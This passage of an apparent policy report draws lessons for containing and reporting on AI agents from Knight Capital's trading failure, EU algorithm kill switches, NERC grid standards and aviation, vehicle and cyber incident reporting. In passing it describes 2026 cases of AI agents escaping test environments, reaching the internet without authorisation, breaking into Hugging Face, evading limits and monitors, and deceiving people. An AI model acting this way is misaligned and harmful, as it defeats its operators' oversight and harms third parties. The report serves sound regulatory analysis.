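| Review the controls at least once a year | Reviews that never considered whether the router could malfunction |
| Have the chief executive certify compliance | A certificate saying only that Knight had "processes" to comply, a drafting error that the chief executive missed |

Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the company satisfied the rule. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked. Daniel Hawke, an SEC enforcement official, said brokers have to ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned (SEC, 2013).

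Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test after the market opened on Monday. It fixed that problem but didn't consider whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in October 2013, in the first case the SEC brought under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what the mistake had already cost the firm. Knight had a strong financial reason to prevent such a mistake, yet it didn't have a second person check the servers. This weakens the case for relying on liability to make AI developers careful.

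The case is also weak evidence against the rule itself, because a broker that had followed it would probably have stopped the orders much sooner. The failure lay in relying on Knight to judge its own compliance. An examiner could have found the gap before August by sending a burst of duplicate orders through a test copy of the router.

The errors the rule has prevented are hard to count, because a blocked order causes no loss and makes no news. Compliance is still uneven. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, lists firms that set unreasonable limits or rely on suppliers' controls without understanding how they work. Patel's *SEC Settles Charges against Broker-Dealer Personnel for Violating Market Structure Rules* describes a chief executive in Utah who, according to the SEC, signed the yearly certificate without being familiar with the rule.

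### Europe's more detailed version

EU rules are more specific. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm to test its trading algorithms in an environment separate from live trading. The firm may use a supplier's test environment but keeps full responsibility for the testing. Before an algorithm goes live, the firm must limit the number and value of orders the algorithm can send and the number of markets it can reach.

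During trading, the trader in charge and an independent risk team must both watch the algorithm, with alerts that appear within five seconds of a problem. The firm must also have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders. It must know which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order so that it can stop one without stopping everything. ESMA (2017), the EU's markets regulator, calls this ability essential when an algorithm isn't behaving as expected.

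Cancelling unfilled orders might not have helped Knight much, because its orders were filled so quickly. Another European rule, which would probably have helped more, requires a trading system to switch itself off after a set number of repeated executions, without waiting for anyone to diagnose the fault. It must then stay off until a designated person turns it back on.

Firms must also test their systems once a year with twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. Knight's main monitoring screen fell behind when volumes were high, so it showed inaccurate figures on August 1.

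### From a blackout to binding grid standards

On August 14, 2003, a power failure spread across eight US states and Ontario and left up to 50 million people without electricity, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The August 14, 2003 Blackout One Year Later* (2004). The causes included overgrown trees and operators who didn't know what was happening on their own network, but not a cyberattack. Official investigators also found seven violations of the industry's voluntary reliability standards and described the causes as strikingly similar to those of earlier blackouts (U.S. Department of Energy, 2004).

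The industry had therefore already written down what companies should do, but nobody could make them do it. In 2005 Congress provided for binding standards, which the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) drafts with the industry and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves. NERC had run the voluntary standards under an earlier name. The cybersecurity standards, known as Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP), became mandatory in 2008.

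A utility first sorts its control systems into high, medium and low impact by how much their failure could harm the grid. It must then draw an "electronic security perimeter" around the networks that connect its more important systems. Traffic may cross this boundary only at identified points. The utility must record a reason for each inbound or outbound connection it allows, and block everything else. Other standards cover software updates, staff training, suppliers and recovery from an attack.

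The list of permitted connections is very close to what NIST and its partner agencies now recommend for AI agents. The main difference is that utilities set the boundary mostly to keep intruders out, while an AI developer also has to guard against what the agent inside it might do.

Regional organisations audit the utilities. One of them, ReliabilityFirst, oversees 230 companies, according to E&E News. Fines vary widely. One company, which the regulators didn't name, agreed to a $450,000 penalty in a settlement (RTO Insider, *FERC Approves $450,000 Penalty in ReliabilityFirst*). A consultant interviewed for *The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations* (Sahin, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) recalled a fine of about $10 million that "definitely got the industry's attention".

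### Better security, and a lot of paperwork

Sahin and colleagues interviewed 22 people who had written, applied or audited the CIP standards, and all of them said the standards give the industry a baseline of security. The specialists Ladendorff interviewed for *Effect of NERC CIP Standards on BES Reliability* thought the grid had become more reliable. But these people work with the standards for a living, and their opinions may be too generous. *The effect of the NERC CIP standards*, an article from Idaho National Laboratory, asks whether the claim that the grid is more secure has any data behind it or is only speculation. Successful attacks on the grid are too rare for a simple before-and-after count to show whether the standards have made it more secure.

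The same specialists had many complaints. Ladendorff's interviewees said that companies cared more about complying than about securing their equipment, and that some had removed equipment to avoid the requirements. Sahin and colleagues heard of a company that spent about 2,000 hours gathering evidence for an audit. Some utilities hold mock audits, and one consultant described playing a mean auditor, a neutral one and an overly friendly one who gets staff to say too much.

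Much of the paperwork exists because the standards don't tolerate small mistakes. A utility has to check for security updates every 35 days, and if it misses even one, it has to report a violation. As one interviewee put it, "99.9% effectiveness is still non-compliant." Most interviewees still thought fines were necessary, and more than half thought current penalties weren't a strong enough deterrent.

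FERC estimates that the paperwork takes 833,369 hours and costs about $64.4 million a year, according to PolicyRisk (2026). That is a little over 0.01% of the value of an industry worth nearly $500 billion. The estimate probably leaves out much of the burden, such as new equipment and engineers' time away from other security work, but it suggests that record-keeping alone wouldn't ruin a large AI developer.

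Some of the rules are flawed. The password standard requires a mix of character types, which rules out the long, simple passphrases that many security experts now prefer. Stevens and colleagues (*Compliance Cautions*, 2020) reviewed three security standards line by line, including the CIP standard on system security. They found 148 possible problems across the three, and experts they consulted confirmed 49 of them, according to Sahin and colleagues.

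How much a company gains from security rules depends on how good its security already was. Peterson, a security consultant, saw large improvements at companies that had done little before CIP, but thought the rules distracted those that already had decent programmes. Sahin and colleagues' interviewees had heard from small utilities that they wanted exact instructions, and from large ones that they wanted to find their own solutions. This is a good reason to write different rules for different users of AI agents. A regional hospital with no AI specialists would benefit from a short list of compulsory settings. A frontier developer should have more freedom to choose its containment methods, but an inspector should then try to break them.

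### Small sites and slow revisions

Most of the grid's control systems count as low impact and have fewer requirements. Local distribution networks are mostly not covered by the standards. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine by attacking distribution companies, and SANS's *Ukrainian grid attack how NERC CIP like measures might have helped* points out that similar American facilities would rarely have come under the CIP rules.

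An attacker could also hit many small sites at once. In March 2026 FERC approved stronger protections against these attacks, including checks on remote users and detection of malicious traffic. FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) records an objection from Tammer Haddad, a member of the public, that the new standard would require detecting intruders but not responding to them. FERC replied that utilities must already have response plans. In June an alarm at OpenAI reached the right people but the test continued, which suggests that Haddad's concern was reasonable.

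NERC had recommended these protections in October 2022, so approval took about three and a half years. One reason may be that the industry helps write its own rules. An interviewee told Sahin and colleagues that people from small utilities had joined drafting teams just to keep low-impact sites out of a standard.

Exempting small companies from a containment standard for cyber evaluations would be a mistake, because it could leave out suppliers such as Irregular.

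Grid standards also change too slowly for AI. The existing ones assume that a utility installs and protects its hardware and software on site, which makes it hard to use virtual machines, simulated computers that share one physical machine. In July 2024, NERC asked FERC to approve a revision, and FERC approved it in March 2026. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026), the changes take effect in April 2028. Few of the AI models in use when NERC made the request will still matter by then. The process can go faster, though. When FERC ordered a standard on monitoring internal networks, NERC developed it in about a year.

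### What would work for AI agents

The most useful idea from trading is to put limits outside the software they restrain. If a company lets an agent pay invoices, its bank can refuse any payment above $5,000 or to an unapproved account. These limits work whether the agent has made a mistake, found a shortcut or obeyed an attacker's hidden instructions. They would also cover hijacked agents, which the US agencies' definition of a control incident leaves out.

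Unlike OpenAI's agents, a trading algorithm doesn't try to get around its limits. An agent's limits have to run on a system that the agent has no credentials for and that has been tested against attack.

Knight's staff were connected to the market throughout and could presumably have disconnected the router, but the SEC faulted the company for giving them no clear guidance on when to do so. A law that only required a way to stop a model, as the AI Kill Switch Act would, could leave the same gap. The European cut-off is better because it stops the system first and requires a person to justify restarting it. OpenAI now allows staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, which at Knight would have covered two-thirds of the trading. It would be safer to pause automatically and use the 30 minutes to decide whether to resume.

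Certification by a named executive has a poorer record. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate with the wrong wording, and the chief executive in Utah didn't know the rule. A signature would mean more if the certificate stated facts that someone could disprove, such as when staff last tried to reach the internet from a closed test network and what happened.

Europe's rule on test environments would transfer to AI agents almost unchanged. If the law had made Anthropic fully responsible for the tests that Irregular built, Anthropic would have had a stronger reason to do its own check of the internet connection.

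### Actions that don't fit on an order form

A stock order has a fixed form that specifies the security, whether to buy or sell, the quantity, and often the price. A computer can check these entries against a limit in a fraction of a second, without needing the reason for the order.

Most of what an agent does can't be checked this way. The Claude model that applied for visas used the ordinary form, and the agent that tried to deceive a software volunteer wrote ordinary messages. To block these actions, a control would have to interpret their meaning, which in practice requires another AI model. That model can be wrong, as one of Anthropic's monitors was in the Mythos 5 case.

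Some of an agent's actions can be expressed as numbers or checked against lists. A payment has an amount and a recipient, and a network connection has a destination. A control can also count how many accounts an agent opens or how many records it deletes in an hour. A legislature could soon require trading-style limits, which would work well for these actions but would do little to prevent a false homicide tip.

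Markets also have control points that the internet lacks. Every order passes through an exchange or a similar trading venue under a broker's code, so officials can quickly find out who is responsible, and the exchange can halt trading. Hugging Face had no such way to trace the agents that attacked it. Payment networks, software registries and large online platforms are the nearest thing agents have to an exchange, and they could refuse agents that don't identify their operator. The registry in Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would move toward this for consumer products, but an agent that had escaped from a test could pose as a person.

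## How well mandatory incident reporting works in aviation, road transport and cybersecurity

Regulators in aviation, road transport and cybersecurity have tried to rely less on the kind of voluntary disclosure that revealed most of the 2026 incidents. Their experience suggests that requiring reports by law produces more of them, but that people explain their mistakes more candidly when they have less to fear.

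### Aviation's two channels

In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood an ambiguous instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's safety newsletter *CALLBACK*, no system existed for passing such warnings to other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

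The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American pilots, wanted to hear about near misses of this kind. It realised that pilots wouldn't confide in an agency that could suspend them for breaking the rules, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the pilots' association AOPA. It therefore paid NASA, which has no power over pilots, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in April 1976. Anyone in aviation can report anything that seemed unsafe, and NASA removes names and other identifying details before publishing a report.

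Pilots also get limited protection from penalties. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still record the violation, but it won't fine or suspend a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been unintentional, and the pilot must have had none in the previous five years. Crimes and accidents don't qualify, and NASA passes reports of them to the authorities.

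Accident reporting is separate and compulsory. An aircraft's operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of any accident and of certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* describes it as an independent agency that must investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States. The board determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but it can't issue fines or enforce its recommendations. Lawyers can't use its final reports as evidence in a suit for damages, which makes it easier for the board to focus on causes and leave blame to the courts.

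The voluntary channel receives many more reports. NASA received an average of 11,000 a month in the first part of 2025, according to the *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) from ACSF, a charter airline safety group. At that rate, it would receive about 130,000 a year.

Some of these reports have contributed to new rules. An early NASA analysis described how paperwork, radio calls to the company and conversation had distracted airline crews at dangerous moments. In 1981 the FAA adopted the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential tasks and talk during critical phases of flight, including most flying below 10,000 feet. Fatal accidents had revealed the same problem, so the reports were not the only reason for the rule.

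NASA's reports can show that a hazard exists, but they are a poor guide to how common it is. Pilots have the strongest reason to report mistakes that the FAA may already have noticed, such as flying at the wrong altitude in radar coverage, so those are probably over-represented. NASA also doesn't verify most of what people report. Changes over time are hard to interpret too. In ACSF's programme, monthly reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. ACSF suggested that flying had become safer, winter weather had passed, or members were reporting less.

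### Crash reports for automated vehicles

In June 2021 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), ordered companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. The order now names 106 companies. It distinguishes automated driving systems, which can do all the driving in at least some conditions, from "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human stays attentive. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current reporting thresholds.

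| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Five days | No report on this ground alone |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | No report |

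The deadline starts when the company receives notice of a crash, even if the notice is an allegation it hasn't verified. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

NHTSA used to require companies to report the most serious crashes within one day. In 2025 it extended the deadline to five days. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that companies had to keep staff available at weekends and on holidays to meet the old deadline, while the agency often took several days to follow up. The agency also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash, because the duplicates had little value and sometimes caused confusion. Companies with nothing to report no longer have to file a monthly form confirming it. NHTSA expects companies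 to spend 19,208 hours a year on about 9,574 reports, down from 31,319 hours under the old requirements.

By December 2024, NHTSA had used the reports in investigations involving six companies, according to Engadget's *Trump’s team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that before 2021 the agency's timely information about the crashes they cover was limited and inconsistent. President Trump's transition team recommended repealing the order as excessive, but his administration kept a lighter version and plans to make it a permanent regulation.

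Nobody can tell from the crash reports alone which company's cars are safest. Tesla accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes that companies had reported by late 2024. But Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, pointed out that Tesla has more cars with driver assistance on the road and collects more crash data from them. A carmaker whose vehicles send back little data may never hear about a crash. Companies also don't have to report how far their vehicles travel, so readers of the reports can't calculate crash rates without other data.

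Several organisations and individuals asked NHTSA to require mileage data, near-miss reports or independent verification. The agency declined in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), mainly because of the extra burden. It regards the reports as an early warning of where to investigate, and can ask for mileage once it opens an investigation.

### What happened when Cruise left out the worst part

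On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the 2024 settlement of the case, Cruise left the dragging out of its reports on October 3 and October 11 and first described it in a report on November 3.

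Cruise had given NHTSA a video of the whole event on October 3, before filing the first report. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before that day's meetings with officials, according to Cruise's summary of a review it commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The company had planned to let the "video speak for itself". But the video repeatedly froze because of a poor internet connection, and Michigan Public (2024) reports that Cruise's staff said nothing about what officials had probably missed.

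Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but did not conclude that Cruise had intentionally misled them. Prosecutors later took a harsher view, and in November 2024 Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

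The fines were small for a subsidiary of General Motors. SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024) reports that Cruise paid $500,000 in the criminal case and $1.5 million to NHTSA, and that California's utilities commission had already fined it $112,500. Losing permission to operate hurt the company far more. Chapman (2024), in *NHTSA*, recounts that California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, and that Cruise then halted driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars. General Motors abandoned the robotaxi business in December 2024.

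Cruise corrected its account ten days after the suspension and almost 11 months before NHTSA's penalty. The fine therefore can't explain the correction, although the threat of one might have contributed. The enforcement case led Cruise to review all its earlier reports, and it added missing details to four, which covered low-speed crashes without severe injuries. NHTSA also made Cruise report its mileage, software updates and traffic violations for two years. The penalties produced fuller reports from Cruise, but there is no good evidence that they made other companies more candid.

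Cruise's video also shows why a company shouldn't be able to satisfy a reporting duty by handing over raw records. An AI developer could send a regulator thousands of transcripts without mentioning the one in which an agent deleted a customer's data. A reporting form should require the company to describe the worst known harm and say where the evidence is.

### Cyber incidents in the United States and Europe

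Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022. It will require companies in sectors such as energy, health care and finance to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours.

More than four and a half years later, nobody has to comply yet, because CISA hasn't published the final rule. It published a draft in April 2024, then missed a legal deadline in October 2025 and its own targets of May and September 2026. It sent the final version to the White House on October 1, where it was still under review on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

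Much of the delay reflects a dispute over the rule's scope. CISA estimated that its draft would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). The law firm Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists objections to the draft, including that its definition of an incident would bring CISA too many reports of minor events.

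Companies also complain about duplication. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security found that 22 agencies administered 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* explains that CIRCIA will not replace existing duties. Some defence contractors already have 72 hours to tell the Pentagon about an attack, and a publicly traded company has four business days to tell investors once it decides the attack matters to them. CISA can accept a report a company has already made to another agency only if the two agencies have agreed to share information.

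CIRCIA gives companies a reason to report promptly. Regulators can't use a report by itself to punish the company that filed it, and plaintiffs can't use it as evidence. If a company fails to report, CISA can demand the information by subpoena and may pass the answers to regulators or prosecutors.

Under the EU's NIS2 directive, an organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. The early warning need include little beyond whether the incident looks malicious and could affect other countries. The authorities should reply within 24 hours where possible, and offer advice if the organisation asks for it. Duplication is a problem in Europe too, because a single attack can also require reports under data protection and financial rules. In November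 2025 the European Commission proposed a single portal for all these reports.

Voluntary reporting misses most attacks. The FBI secretly gained access to the Hive ransomware gang's systems in 2022 and found that only about 20% of the gang's victims had reported the attack to law enforcement. This is unusually good evidence because the FBI could compare the gang's records with the reports it had received.

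It is less clear how much CISA does with the reports it gets. On November 9 it introduced a more detailed voluntary form that uses standard terms for attackers' methods, so staff can spot connections between incidents. The change suggests earlier reports were hard to compare. That problem will become much larger when thousands of companies have to report.

### Does compulsion make reports fuller or more guarded?

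The most useful evidence comes from Denmark, where air traffic controllers reported about 15 incidents in 2000. A law the following year made reporting compulsory, but kept the reports confidential and protected those who filed them from punishment, except in cases such as gross negligence. Controllers filed 980 reports in the first year. Reports of aircraft flying too close together rose from about 15 to between 40 and 50, probably because controllers reported more of these incidents rather than because they became more careless. Most of the other new reports concerned smaller problems that nobody had reported before.

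Denmark made reporting mandatory and protected reporters at the same time, so its figures can't show how much each change contributed. NASA's system shows that confidentiality and limited protection can attract a great many reports without a mandate. But a voluntary system misses whatever people prefer to hide, and the Hive case shows that companies can hide a lot.

Companies that must report incidents but get little protection for doing so tend to give guarded accounts. Cruise reported its crash on time but left out the most damaging fact. In October 2024 four technology companies agreed to pay the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) between $990,000 and $4 million each over charges that they had played down hacks to investors. These cases don't show how common guarded reporting is, because regulators catch only some of it.

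Mandatory reporting works best for facts that someone else could check, such as whether an airbag opened or an agent reached an outside server. It works less well for explanations of why an incident happened, because only the people involved may know, for example, that they ignored an alarm. A law can therefore punish a company for leaving out known facts while protecting employees who admit honest mistakes.

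The five systems combine these features in different ways.

| System | Threshold | Near misses | Confidentiality | Independent investigation | Feedback to industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident notice to the NTSB | Accidents and listed serious incidents | Some | Final reports are public | Yes | Findings and recommendations |
| NASA's reporting system | Anything that seemed unsafe | Yes | NASA removes names | No | Alerts, newsletter and public database |
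| NHTSA's order | Crashes that meet set criteria | No | Mostly public, but companies can ask to withhold their description of the crash | No; NHTSA itself investigates some | Monthly data; recalls |
| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | Substantial cyber incidents | Voluntary | Exempt from public records law | No | Anonymised summaries |
| NIS2 | Significant incidents | Voluntary | Usually confidential | No | Early reply, with advice on request |

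Incident reporting is incomplete in all three sectors. Aviation's is the most complete because it runs two systems side by side, one at NASA and one at the NTSB, and neither agency can punish pilots.

### What would have revealed the 2026 incidents sooner

A lower reporting threshold would have helped most in the OpenAI case, where staff noticed agents' unauthorised internet access in late May. A law modelled on NHTSA's crash order, which covers only crashes that cause some damage or injury, would not have covered this. A law requiring a report within five days of any breach of an operator's network limits would have produced one in early June, about five weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

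NHTSA's rule about unverified allegations would have given the Australian government earlier notice in the Medicare case. OpenAI checked the facts before it told the government on September 10. If the deadline had started with the first credible sign in August, the government would have heard by the first days of September.

A short first deadline also makes more sense for AI agents than it did for cars, because an agent may still be inside someone's systems when the incident is reported, while a crash is already over. An early warning within 24 hours of OpenAI discovering the July 5 takeover, like the one in NIS2, would have reached officials two days before agents got back onto the internet. Five days would be enough for a breach that has clearly ended.

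Sharing warnings between companies could have prevented some of the break-ins in Irregular's tests. It is unclear whether Google or Irregular knew in May that Gemini had got out through an open connection. If either did, an industry-wide alert could have prompted Anthropic to check its own connections well before July. In a similar aviation case, United's 1974 warning never reached TWA.

A reporting deadline would not have helped with incidents that nobody had noticed, so a reporting law would need to make companies keep and search their records. Developers should also report how many runs had internet access, so that a regulator can calculate an incident rate. The equivalent figure for vehicles is mileage, which NHTSA doesn't collect.

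A confidential channel for employees might have received the May and June warnings, but copying NASA's system wouldn't be enough. Pilots report partly to avoid losing their licences, which AI engineers don't have. Engineers are more likely to fear their employer than the government, so they would need protection from dismissal and a recipient that keeps their names from the company. The White House's task force is poorly suited to receive such reports because it has told companies to cooperate with law enforcement.

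An independent investigator like the NTSB wouldn't have uncovered the incidents earlier, because it starts work after someone reports them. But unlike METR, it could have set the scope of its own inquiry.

NHTSA's experience is a good reason not to require monthly forms from companies with nothing to report, or separate reports from a developer and its testing company when they know the same facts. These requirements would mainly add paperwork, as would routine updates on an unchanged case.

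The worst mistake would be to define a near miss too broadly. Anthropic's search flagged 9.2 million transcripts. If each required a two-hour report, the time NHTSA estimates for a crash report, the company would spend 18.4 million hours on them. Confirmed breaches are far fewer, with the Mitiga co-founder estimating about 80 for July to October. Even if each report took 200 hours, 80 reports would take 16,000 hours, less than companies already spend each year reporting crashes to NHTSA.
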